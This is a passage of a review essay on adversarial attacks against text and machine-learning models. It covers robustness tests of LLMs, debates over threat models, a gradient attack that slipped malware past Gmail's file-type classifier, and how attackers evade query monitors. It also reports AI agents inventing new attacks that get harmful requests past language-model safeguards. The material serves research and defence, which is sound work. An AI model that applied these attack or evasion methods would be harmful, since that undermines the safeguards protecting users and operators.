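| Altered word endings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Synonyms | 44 | 32 | 20 | 14 |
| Words suggested by a language model | 46 | 44 | 32 | 20 |

Since heavier changes are generally less valid, RobTest gives them less weight. It calculates a score $\theta$ at each amount of change, orders the scores from the heaviest change to the lightest, and combines them step by step:

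$$V_1 = \theta_1, \qquad V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the lightest change accounts for half of the final score and the next lightest for a quarter. A smaller $\beta$ puts less emphasis on heavily altered texts in this formula, although the paper says it puts more. In the paper's comparison, the amount of change predicted human judgements of validity better than sentence similarity, grammar errors or perplexity did.

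Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the number of altered words had no effect on validity, but they counted a text as valid if readers gave it the original label, while RobTest's annotators also required the meaning to be preserved. Dyrmishi and colleagues did find that heavier edits preserved less meaning, so the two results are compatible.

However, the weighting doesn't solve the problem of invalid examples in synonym attacks, because more than half of them were invalid even at the lightest level, which counts most. Chen and colleagues suggest using the human validity ratings as weights in future, which would address the problem more directly.

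### Tests of current language models

Researchers still run tests like these on large language models, and some add distractions like Jia and Liang's to school arithmetic problems. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added two irrelevant details to mathematics problems in Bangla, and the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20%. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer do better, but in *DAGGER* (2026) they still lost between 14.2 and 19.9 percentage points. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that one small reasoning model paid much more attention to the irrelevant text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. RobTest treats added distractions as something only malicious users produce, which seems too narrow, since ordinary questions often contain irrelevant details.

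*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of the recent tests, has no attacker and does not search for changes tailored to each model. It applied a fixed list of changes to well-known benchmarks and tested commercial and open models. A change counted as valid if it kept the correct answer and the information needed to reach it. A language model judged samples of every kind of change, human experts checked the riskier kinds, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all crucial information. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for four of the eight models, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure uses the most harmful change in its category.

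| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Characters added around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These losses are far smaller than the drops that targeted attacks caused in older classifiers, but large enough to matter when developers compare models whose scores differ by a point or two. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

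Romanou and colleagues also separated hard questions from unstable answers. Let $Y$ be 1 when a model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

A question adds only to $V_{\text{item}}$ if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, but adds to $V_{\text{prompt}}$ if the model gets some versions right and others wrong. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ made up roughly half of the variance for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. The researchers treat these shares as upper bounds because they ran each test once, so some of the variance may come from randomness in the models' output.

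Some apparent fragility also comes from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions. On one benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% when software scored the answers by the probability of each option. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of rigid scoring. Scoring does not explain all of it, though, because in their human check, the answers to 27% of the sampled questions were right under some instructions and wrong under others.

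The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions, mostly by paraphrasing them, and paraphrasing did little harm in *Brittlebench* except to GPT-5. Typing errors hurt every model in *Brittlebench*, and rigid scoring probably doesn't explain that. Rigid scoring could more plausibly explain why the smallest Llama model lost 21.6 points when stray characters were added around the prompt.

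Larger models are generally more robust to altered text, but they are not immune to it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that scale and fine-tuning both reduce sensitivity to irrelevant changes. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a French benchmark, found that larger models kept more of their accuracy on heavily altered text, but their confidence was not consistently more reliable.

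Researchers also continue to run white-box tests. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) uses both white-box and black-box attacks on models that reason in internal numbers instead of written words. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares gradient-guided edits with random edits at the same positions. Earlier attack papers would have benefited from this control, which distinguishes the harm caused by the gradient-guided search from the harm that any damage to those words would cause.

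Researchers now check validity more often, but not always. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) includes a reworded mathematics problem only if its numbers and correct answer are unchanged and a language model confirms that its meaning is unchanged. By contrast, *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) altered students' answers to test an automatic grader and found that synonym swaps harmed its performance most. In the two failures the researchers examined, the swap had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so the grader may have been right to mark the answers down.

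Results are also still hard to compare across studies. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a robustness score depends on which changes the tester allows and, if a second model measures similarity, on which model is used. *perturber* (2026) offers a catalogue of 68 precisely defined changes, because researchers have been writing their own versions of the same changes and getting scores they can't directly compare.

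## The dispute over assuming observed attackers or the strongest possible ones

Chen and colleagues presented security research as the field that starts from actual security scenarios, but many security researchers would say that this doesn't describe their own conferences. Security researchers agree that an attack paper needs a threat model, but they disagree about which attackers it should describe. Some want the attackers that companies actually face, who have limited time, money and knowledge. Others want the strongest attacker a defence could meet, even if nobody has seen one yet.

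### Threat models for whole systems

Apruzzese and colleagues, four of whom worked at companies such as Meta and Norton, took four positions in the best-known argument for basing threat models on real attackers.

Apruzzese and colleagues first argue that a threat model must specify what the attacker knows and can do for every component of the system. A spammer who knows everything about a filter's classifier but nothing about the software that cleans up the text beforehand has only limited knowledge of the system. They want researchers to drop the terms "white-box" and "black-box", because one paper's "gray-box" attacker can have the same knowledge as another's "white-box" attacker. They would prefer researchers to state whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of a named component.

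Next, they want threat models to include costs for both attacker and defender. A system's designer would estimate how likely an attack is by comparing what it costs with what it earns, then combine that likelihood with the damage to get the risk. A defence is worth building if the risk justifies its cost. Costs should include people's time and expertise, which query counts leave out. For example, most people who see an advertisement for fake sunglasses don't buy any, so professional spammers have to post a great deal, which makes them conspicuous. A spammer who carefully imitated an ordinary user would be harder to catch but would earn too little for the effort, so a site can reasonably let its behavioural checks miss the few who try.

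The third position is that companies and academics should work together. Researchers outside Google found that certain character changes made Google Translate give wrong translations, but they couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the processing before it. Companies could help by publishing outlines of their systems, or by paying, under clear rules, for reports of faults.

Finally, Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to release their code and the field to treat mistakes in it as something to learn from. They suspect that some researchers keep code private for fear of criticism. Their example is DeepSec, a platform for testing attacks and defences. Its public code helped other researchers find flaws in its evaluation.

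Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had reached similar conclusions from inside a company. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, had full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. Many of the weaknesses they found came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. For example, one model might fail to stop an invalid input, and later models would then process something they weren't built to handle.

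Evtimov and colleagues' attacks also seldom worked on the first attempt, even though the attackers knew every component and parameter. The team therefore suggests that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs. They borrow the idea of a *work factor* from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on computer security. Perfect security is usually impossible, so a defence should require far more effort from attackers than from the defender.

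### When a robust model is worth its price

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put this reasoning into a formula. Training a model to resist adversarial examples usually makes it less accurate on honest inputs. Let $A$ be the normal model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack beats the normal model, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on everything else. The two models then cost the same when

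$$c_a\, p\, (A - z) = c_n\, (1-p)\, z$$

The left side is the damage that the robust model prevents, and the right side is the damage from its extra mistakes on honest inputs. If both kinds of error are equally damaging, this simplifies to $z = pA$. With a normal accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, a loss of less than one percentage point. This calculation leaves out training, which can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against training one.

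The advice depends heavily on a successful attack costing the same as an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs may differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan out of legal reach. If the attack costs ten times as much, the robust model can lose 8.7 points under the formula instead of 0.95.

A company can also reduce $p$ by asking for a credit card at sign-up, adding hand-written rules, or retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. It can roughly estimate $p$ by checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand. Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models when attackers can get hold of the model itself. For instance, anyone can buy and take apart antivirus software for home computers, and a break-in can expose a model that a company meant to keep private.

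### What an evasion attack presupposes

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* raises similar doubts about published attacks. It considers what an attacker would need before starting, whether having it would indicate a larger security problem, and whether ordinary security measures already deal with that problem.

Its main example is a USENIX Security 2023 paper in which a hospital employee wants to look at a patient's record without permission, and makes other record requests so that a detector won't flag that one. The attack assumes white-box access to the detector. Doctors and nurses wouldn't normally have this, and someone in the IT department who did could bypass the detector. A weaker version assumes that the employee knows only part of the hospital's access log. But 30% of one week's log is about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day for seven days would know of 140.

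According to the critique, reviewers accept assumptions like these in attack papers but expect defences to be almost perfect, even against an attacker who knows how they work and can query the model without limit. To test an attack without unlimited queries, the researchers added a simple monitor to an image classifier they had already trained to resist attacks. The monitor looked for near-duplicates among the last 50 queries. A score-based attack succeeded in all 100 trials without the monitor, but in only 13 before the monitor caught it.

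Attackers who mixed in enough harmless queries got past the monitor almost every time, but they needed many more queries and had to guess how far back the monitor's memory went. According to the critique, such delays are valuable because they give the defender time to respond.

### The case against relying on ignorance

The opposing argument predates machine learning. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military code should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that hiding a design can make an attack harder. But defenders come to depend on the secret and feel safer than they are, and secrecy also tends to lead to weaker designs over time.

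Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, arguing that researchers should assume attackers know how a defence works, even if they can't see the model's parameters. A defence may still rely on limited secrets, such as fresh random numbers for each input, but its designers have to justify each secret and make sure attackers can't work it out through queries.

Past failures explain this strictness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven published defences that make a model's gradients hard to use, which stops standard attacks but not attacks adapted to the defence. It also argues that a model is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) assumes attackers with a lot of computing power because it evaluates whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. It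 argues that a defence should not be called secure in the way that encryption is if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can overcome it in a day. Evtimov and colleagues would give a defence credit for a day's delay if the delay made the attack unprofitable.

Monitoring queries for repeated probing has a gap too, because it cannot detect a *transfer attack*. In this attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, prepares the adversarial example on it, and contacts the real system only to deliver that example. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems but considers transfer attacks the most realistic and threatening.

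The lack of known gradient attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a fooled system records the attacker's input as legitimate. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that the only sure way to learn whether attackers used gradients would be to ask them, and that real attackers may be computing gradients even though no one can prove it. This argument is strongest for rare, careful attacks, such as those on fraud detectors. A large spam campaign is harder to miss because recipients can report it.

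### A gradient attack on Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) quotes the slogan that real attackers don't compute gradients and describes a case where an attacker would have good reason to compute them.

Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first identifies each file's type, with help from a small neural network called Magika, and then sends the file to a scanner for that type. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for something else can avoid the PDF scanner. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so anyone could have had white-box access.

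The researchers adapted a gradient method designed for attacking language models. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, and they used the method to choose which of those bytes to change. The file still had to open and work as before. Across seven common file types, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, the researchers then sent a malicious PDF past the whole system to their own account. They had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name because a separate rule appeared to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. Some recipients would have had trouble opening the file without the extension.

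The team next tested how much secrecy would help. When Gmail's model was a privately retrained copy, the attack's success rate with 10 changed bytes fell from 90% to 35%. But attackers could recover most of that loss by training several copies of their own and finding changes that fooled all of them. Scrambling the bytes with one round of a standard cipher and a secret key before the network read them worked better. Even an attacker with a lot of computing power, who knew the method but not the key, succeeded only 20% of the time with 50 changed bytes. Google put this defence into Gmail.

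The design follows Kerckhoffs's principle, with a public method and a secret key, but its goal is close to that of Evtimov and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika no longer the weakest part of the system, not to eliminate adversarial examples. They also admit that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, since a determined attacker could change more. Their work shows that a gradient-based attack on a major product could have been practical, but not that any criminal used one.

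### The price at which an attacker switches

Whether criminals start using such methods depends partly on price. The earlier formula for a spammer's sales left out what the attack costs. If the watch seller sends $n$ messages, a share $s$ is delivered, each of those earns $v$ on average, and the attack costs $c$, then

$$\text{profit} = n\,s\,v - c$$

In an invented example, a spammer sends a million messages and earns one cent for each one delivered. The spammer can cheaply misspell a few words, or pay more to hire a specialist, who trains a substitute filter and uses its gradients to choose better wording.

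| | Misspelling | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages delivered | 5% | 40% |
| Income (dollars) | 500 | 4,000 |
| Cost of the attack (dollars) | 100 | 5,000 |
| Profit (dollars) | 400 | −1,000 |

The spammer will choose misspelling, although the gradient attack gets eight times as many messages through. The two attacks are equally profitable when the gradient attack costs

$$c^* = 100 + 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times (0.40 - 0.05) = 3{,}600$$

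Below 3,600 dollars, the spammer switches to the costly attack. If the filter learns to read misspellings and lets only 1% through, the cheap attack earns nothing and the costly one still loses money, so the spammer gives up. The best argument for studying observed attackers is that a defence against a crude trick can put the spammer out of business without any protection against gradient-based attacks.

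But the price can change quickly. Suppose 4,800 of the 5,000 dollars pays for designing the gradient attack and 200 for running it. If the same attack works for two campaigns, it costs 2,600 dollars per campaign and becomes the better choice. If somebody publishes it as a free tool, every spammer can run it for 200 dollars. A criminal who steals bank passwords and earns ten cents per delivered message would already use the gradient attack, since he would switch at any price below 35,100 dollars.

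Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a 2022 Twitter argument that was largely about whether attackers can spread the design cost in this way. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, thought the expensive part was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, not finding an adversarial example. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale, and that the attacker would then have to rewrite the tool. Battista Biggio, co-author of *Wild Patterns*, replied that the research was meant to show that some designs were much less secure than others, not to defeat a real antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point, since companies worry about attacks at scale while the attacks imagined in many papers are subtler.

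A difficult method has become easy to use before. Raff and colleagues note that malware authors can already disguise their files with ready-made "packing" tools, which is one reason they don't need machine learning. Nasr and colleagues released the code for their defence but not for their attack, in case criminals used it in malware campaigns. That decision is in some tension with the call by Apruzzese and colleagues for more open code, although they accept that withholding it can be legitimate.

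AI may make attacks easier to design even if nobody publishes a tool. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) introduced a test of whether language models could break published defences for image classifiers on their own, and described the task as hard but not intractable for the models of the time. *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had invented new white-box attacks on language models. The agents had a library of existing attacks, their past results, and a program that scored each new idea under a fixed computing budget. Against one open safety model, their best attacks succeeded on up to 80% of harmful requests they had not seen, compared with at most 50% for existing methods. Some attacks the agents developed on other models also worked against a model trained to resist manipulation.

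That is good evidence that AI can do skilled design work, which accounts for most of the specialist's fee in the example. It is weaker evidence about access, because the agents could compute gradients on the models they studied, and a spammer usually can't do that on a mail provider's filter. It also doesn't show that criminals are profiting. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) judged that its own AI-assisted attacks were probably still too expensive to pay off, but only for the time being. The cost of running a language model of a given ability had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 in three years.

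### Predicting attackers or bounding them

Apruzzese and colleagues mainly want to use a threat model to predict which attacks are likely, so that a company can decide what to fix. Carlini and colleagues want to use it to set a bound, so that a defence that survives the test will also survive any weaker attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that research may assume attackers with perfect knowledge, but they object when reviewers reject a defence only because it addresses a weaker attacker whom companies are likely to meet. One of their own reviewers considered it reasonable to design a defence for attackers who can only send queries, but not to design one that works only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing.

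A prediction fails when prices or attackers change, and a bound can fail if the supposedly strongest attacker has a weakness that the researchers overlooked. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 versions of a program that detects intrusions into computer networks. They called white-box access highly unrealistic for such systems but assumed it anyway, reasoning that a design that withstood it would do even better in practice. A small neural network with about 30 input features kept the attack success rate below 30% under the largest input changes, while the rate exceeded 50% for larger networks trained to resist attacks.

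However, the researchers attribute part of this result to the small network's gradients being hard to follow, the weakness that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* exposed. They tested only gradient attacks, even though they say the most practical attacks in this field are simple changes that use no gradients. The small network may well resist those too, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

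In word-substitution attacks, the attacker is allowed to know every parameter of a hate-speech filter but not to make the visible edits that Chen and colleagues expect from real users. Testing a filter against these attacks therefore doesn't show how people posting abuse will try to evade it, or how well the strongest attacker could.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) offers a compromise for a related problem, in which someone trains a copy of a language model on its outputs. It proposes basing the attacker's budget on their next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch, and reporting how a defence performs against several kinds of attacker. A spam filter, for example, could be tested against a spammer who sees only its decisions, one who has a substitute filter, and one who has the real filter's parameters. The mail provider could then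 prepare for the spammer who sees only decisions and know how much worse the other two would be.

How much weight to give each result depends on how easily the defender can correct a mistake. A mail provider that updates its filter every day can rely on predictions, because a wrong one may lead to only a few days of extra spam. A developer who publishes a model's parameters can't take them back, and so has much more reason to want a worst-case bound.

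## What surveys of published papers show

Chen and colleagues claim that NLP papers stress novel methods and security papers stress actual scenarios. One could test this by counting papers, and three groups of researchers have made relevant counts, but none counted the same things in both fields.

### Eleven attack papers and their tasks

Chen and colleagues support the NLP half of the claim with a table of earlier attack papers and the tasks on which each paper tested its attack. The table has 12 rows, but one paper appears twice, so it covers 11 papers from 2018 to 2021. Eight came out at ACL, EMNLP or NAACL, two at AAAI, and one as a preprint. The tasks occur this often:

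| Task | Papers (out of 11) |
|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 11 |
| Textual entailment | 9 |
| News or topic classification | 8 |
| Fake-news detection | 2 |
| Hate-speech detection | 1 |

Only three of the papers include a security task, meaning one where someone gains by fooling the model. TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which both substitute words, were tested on fake-news detection. The third attack, which rewrites sentences in a different style, was tested on hate-speech detection.

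The security-related share is even smaller when counted by dataset instead of by paper, because a paper can count as security research with only one security-related dataset. TextFooler, for example, used seven datasets, and only one of them contained fake news. Across all 11 papers, three of the 43 uses of a dataset (7%) are security-related.

Three out of 11 is a very rough guide to the whole literature, though. Suppose that the 11 papers were a random sample of all attacks on text. The Wilson interval gives the range of true shares that would fit an observed share $\hat p$ in a sample of size $n$:

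$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence and $\hat p = 3/11$, the interval runs from about 10% to 57%, so security tasks could be rare in attack papers or appear in more than half of them. For sentiment analysis, 11 out of 11 gives a narrower interval, from 74% to 100%. The table is decent evidence that NLP researchers nearly always tested on sentiment, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how often they also tested on something an attacker would care about.

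The sample also wasn't random. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they chose the papers, and four of the 11 share at least one author with the critique. They probably listed the attacks they knew best, which is fine for illustrating a complaint, but no interval can correct for that kind of selection. They left out *ReinforceBug* (2021), an attack tested on spam email, tweets and toxic comments as well as reviews. Adding that paper would raise the share from 27% to 33%. An older survey, *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), also lists an attack on spam detection, and none of the 11 papers used spam.

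A survey that classifies experiments by the name of their task can count one as security research even when nobody has a clear reason to attack the system. For example, Chen and colleagues put together a collection of security datasets, and one of its two misinformation datasets consists of genuine news and satire. The satire comes from 14 websites that openly say they publish satire, so their writers have no obvious reason to evade a satire detector.

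### Three papers about criminals' language

There is much less evidence for the security half of the claim. Chen and colleagues mention a "pilot survey" of security research but don't report how they chose the papers or how many they read. They cite three examples, all different in kind from the attacks in their table.

In *Seeking Nonsense, Looking for Trouble* (IEEE S&P 2016), Liao, Yuan and colleagues used language analysis to find websites that criminals had hacked and filled with illicit advertising. The criminals exploited weaknesses in the websites, and the researchers looked for text whose meaning didn't fit the site, such as advertisements for cheap Viagra on a university's website.

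In *Reading Thieves' Cant*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2018) developed an automatic way to identify and interpret the jargon of online criminal markets. They found it in 25% of the communications they studied and described how it helps criminals talk to each other on legitimate forums. In the third example, Wang and colleagues (NDSS 2020) investigated online shopping fraud through automated chats with the criminals. A summary of the research project behind that work, *Understanding and Discovering Emerging Cybercrimes through Automatic Analysis of Online Text Traces*, lists both studies as work towards automated defences against cybercrime.

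All three papers use language analysis to study crime, and none presents an attack on an NLP model. Chen and colleagues compare them with papers that try to make language models fail. Because the two groups of papers have different purposes, the comparison doesn't show that security researchers care more about attackers. Xiaojing Liao and XiaoFeng Wang also co-authored all three papers, so the examples may reflect one collaboration more than a whole field.

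NLP conferences also publish detection research. Two datasets in the security collection come from 2017 EMNLP papers, one on satirical news and the other on hoaxes, propaganda and satire. If detecting illicit adverts counts as working on an actual scenario, detecting hoaxes should too, and the contrast between the fields becomes less clear.

Chen and colleagues introduce the comparison as a gap in "security research topics", which, read more charitably, could cover all work on security and language, including detection. On that reading, the three examples do show that security researchers use language tools on real crimes. They still don't show that security researchers' attacks on text models are more realistic than NLP researchers' attacks, which is the comparison that matters for a criticism of attack papers.

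### Attacks on text from a security starting point

A like-for-like comparison requires attacks on text models published at security conferences. *TextBugger* (2018), which appeared at NDSS in 2019, is an obvious candidate. It used sentiment analysis, a standard task that all 11 papers in the table used, and toxic-content detection, a security task. Only three of the 11 papers included a security task.

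The paper was more realistic in its choice of targets. Its attack fooled commercial text services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, and texts prepared against the researchers' own offline models often worked on the online services as well. In a user study, the changes had little effect on people's understanding, which is what a spammer or a person posting abuse would want.

The attacker's access is less realistic. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed papers from security conferences and recorded the weakest attacker that each paper assumed. In *TextBugger*, a paper from one of the four main security conferences, even the weakest attacker sees probabilities as well as labels. This is the same score-based access that Chen and colleagues found unrealistic in NLP papers.

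*ReinforceBug* reports a more practical fault in *TextBugger*. In its tests, *TextBugger* changed more than 59% of the words on average, and it altered 9% of the web links in a set of emails and 98% of those in a set of tweets. *ReinforceBug* is a competing attack, so its developers had a reason to look for such faults, but a broken link makes a message useless to a spammer or any other attacker who needs readers to click on it, even if the message passes the filter. *TextBugger* was published at a security conference, so evidently even attacks published there do not always preserve what the attacker needs.

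Other work does start from an observed crime. *MAWSEO* (2023) concerns people who edit wiki articles so that searches on the wiki lead readers to illicit businesses. The researchers built a system that writes such edits automatically. Each edit has to raise the article's rank in search results, get past vandalism detectors, stay on topic, and make readers aware of the promotion without alarming them. Most of these requirements come from how the crime makes money, and an ordinary similarity score would measure very few of them.

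*MAWSEO* also claims to be the first work to show that this kind of edit can be automated. It therefore has both a new method and an actual scenario, so a survey needs to score the two qualities separately instead of sorting papers into "novelty" or "scenario".

### Eighty-eight papers from security conferences

Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed the security side far more carefully, although they covered attacks on every kind of machine learning, not just text. They downloaded all 1,549 papers from the proceedings of the four main security conferences for 2019 to 2021. They took the papers from the machine learning sessions and scanned the titles and abstracts of the rest, which left 131 candidates. They then excluded 43, including those on federated learning (training one model across many separate devices) and those that proposed no original attack or defence.

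This left 88 papers, 64 mainly about attacks and 24 mainly about defences. Two of the researchers independently read each paper and answered 12 questions about it, then discussed their answers. Because the survey tried to include every relevant paper from those conferences and years, sampling error is much less of a concern than it is for the 11 NLP papers. The remaining risks are missed papers and disagreements over coding, and the team reports several debates over how to judge realism.

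The results don't look like a field whose papers usually revolve around actual scenarios:

| Feature | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Tests on image data | 63% |
| Tests on malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |
| Experiments on standard benchmarks | 80% |
| Experiments on real machine learning systems | 20% |
| Reproduces more of the system than the model alone | 20% |
| No mention of costs or economics | 27% |

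The 5% looks too low. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues list, five use malware data and two use phishing data, which already makes 8%. Another five use network data. Including them would give 14%, though not all of them are about intrusion detection. The classic problems of computer security are a small minority on any of these counts.

Many security papers would also fail the standard that Chen and colleagues apply to NLP papers, because testing an image attack on a benchmark of labelled photographs is much like testing a text attack on film reviews. Both fields share the habit they criticise, which appears to be common in research on adversarial examples generally.

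Using image data doesn't make an attack unrealistic, so the 63% isn't the share of unrealistic papers. One of the 88 papers showed that projected "phantom" figures could make real self-driving cars stop. Only about half the papers study evasion, and the choice of data matters less for some of the others. For example, a method that reveals whether a person's record was in the training data may work much the same on photographs as on medical files. The 20% of papers that experimented on real systems is a better measure of realism, but nobody has produced the same figure for NLP conferences.

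Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that many researchers avoid commercial systems because permission to experiment on them is hard to get. If they are right, we can infer little about what researchers value from their use of benchmarks. An NLP researcher who wants to test a mail provider's filter would also struggle to get permission, and may well use a benchmark instead.

Security papers were also changing quickly. Image data appeared in over 75% of the papers from 2019 but 50% of those from 2021. Fewer than 30% of the 2019 papers measured costs, compared with more than 60% in the following two years. A comparison of NLP papers from 2018 with security papers from 2021 would therefore reflect changes over time as well as differences between the fields.

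Judging by their titles, only a handful of the survey's 88 papers are about fooling models that process text. Two of them, *TextBugger* and *TextShield* (a defence from USENIX Security 2020), share four authors. Even a complete count of three years at the four main security conferences would include too few papers on text to show how security researchers as a group attack it.

### Eighty papers from NLP conferences

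In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) asked whether security research at NLP conferences follows the professional habits of computer security. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", and kept the relevant results. Their sample has 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024: 33 on adversarial attacks, 33 on *backdoors* (hidden triggers that someone plants in a model) and 14 on recovering private data. Each group includes defences as well as attacks.

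To see how much of the field their sample of 80 papers covered, Lent and colleagues traced the papers that cite 11 widely used works in NLP and kept those with words such as "attack" or "defence" in the title or abstract. About 200 of these were at the main NLP conferences, including 70 of the 80 sampled papers. They conclude that their sample covered at least 35% of the relevant work at those conferences. That is a good share for a survey of this kind, although a search for the word "security" favours papers that use it.

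None of the 80 papers surveyed reported *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which researchers privately warn a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it. If the sample were random, the upper limit of the Wilson interval for the true rate would be below 5%. Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics at all. Twenty-nine, or 36%, had no usable code, because the researchers had released none or because the link was broken or led to an empty repository.

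Papers on adversarial attacks, the kind of attack that Chen and colleagues criticise, discussed ethics less often than papers on backdoors at the same conferences. According to the list of papers, 22 of the 33 on adversarial attacks had no discussion of ethics, compared with nine of the 33 on backdoors. None of the six papers from 2019 and 2020 discussed ethics, while just over half of the later papers did.

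The absence of disclosure is harder to interpret. In most of the papers, researchers attacked or defended openly available models such as BERT and RoBERTa, or small models they had trained themselves, which have no outside vendor to warn. Lent and colleagues argue that BERT and RoBERTa could be candidates for disclosure because Google and Meta still distribute them, but they concede that a flaw in a model often can't be patched with a few lines of code. They also could only record what the papers reported, so a researcher who emailed a company but didn't mention it in the paper would be counted as not having disclosed.

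There is no comparable figure for security conferences, because Apruzzese and colleagues did not record whether researchers disclosed their attacks. Security researchers may not disclose more often, even though the practice comes from their field, because they have nobody to warn either when they attack an image classifier they built themselves.

Both surveys checked for public code, and the expected difference between the fields doesn't appear. About 49% of the 88 security papers had no public code, compared with 36% in NLP. The security figure fell from 75% in 2019 to 35% in 2021, so the two fields may have improved at different times. Lent and colleagues treat the lack of code as a failure to meet a norm of computer security, but many security researchers weren't meeting that norm at the time either.

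The survey leaves the question of problem choice mostly open, because Lent and colleagues recorded the datasets in each paper but did not classify them by whether anyone would gain from an attack. Their list includes at least one NLP paper with an obvious payoff, a 2022 NAACL paper that fools a stock-prediction model by altering tweets. A trader could make money from this attack, but stock prediction is not among the five security tasks that Chen and colleagues define, so a survey limited to those tasks would miss the paper.

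The findings offer some indirect support for the criticism. Lent and colleagues observe that researchers generally justify this kind of work by the need to raise awareness of newly discovered vulnerabilities. Researchers with that aim would be expected to take some interest in who is vulnerable and how to reach them. None of the eighty papers reports a warning, which suggests that the security purpose often had little influence on what the researchers did, whatever tasks they chose. Chen and colleagues complained about this gap between stated purpose and actual work, but these figures can't show that it is wider in NLP than in security.

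### Novelty and what reviewers reward

None of these surveys counted how often NLP papers stress a new method. The closest evidence comes from Roth and colleagues, who observe that many text attacks may differ in only one component. This could be because researchers need something new to publish, but it could just as easily be because they are improving a shared tool one part at a time.

The most direct statement that researchers value novelty comes from the security side, which complicates the contrast with NLP. Apruzzese and colleagues were not surprised that most of the 88 papers they surveyed focused on attacks, because attack papers "are typically considered to have a higher novelty value". They say this is because an attack comes from a different threat model or concerns a new domain. They offer this as an explanation and didn't measure it, but several of them have long experience of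 the field.

If they are right, both communities value novelty but disagree about what should be new. An NLP researcher might propose a better way to search for synonyms, while a security researcher might propose an attacker nobody had considered, such as one who fools a car with a projector. A new threat model can still be unrealistic, as in the example of the hospital employee with white-box access to the detector.

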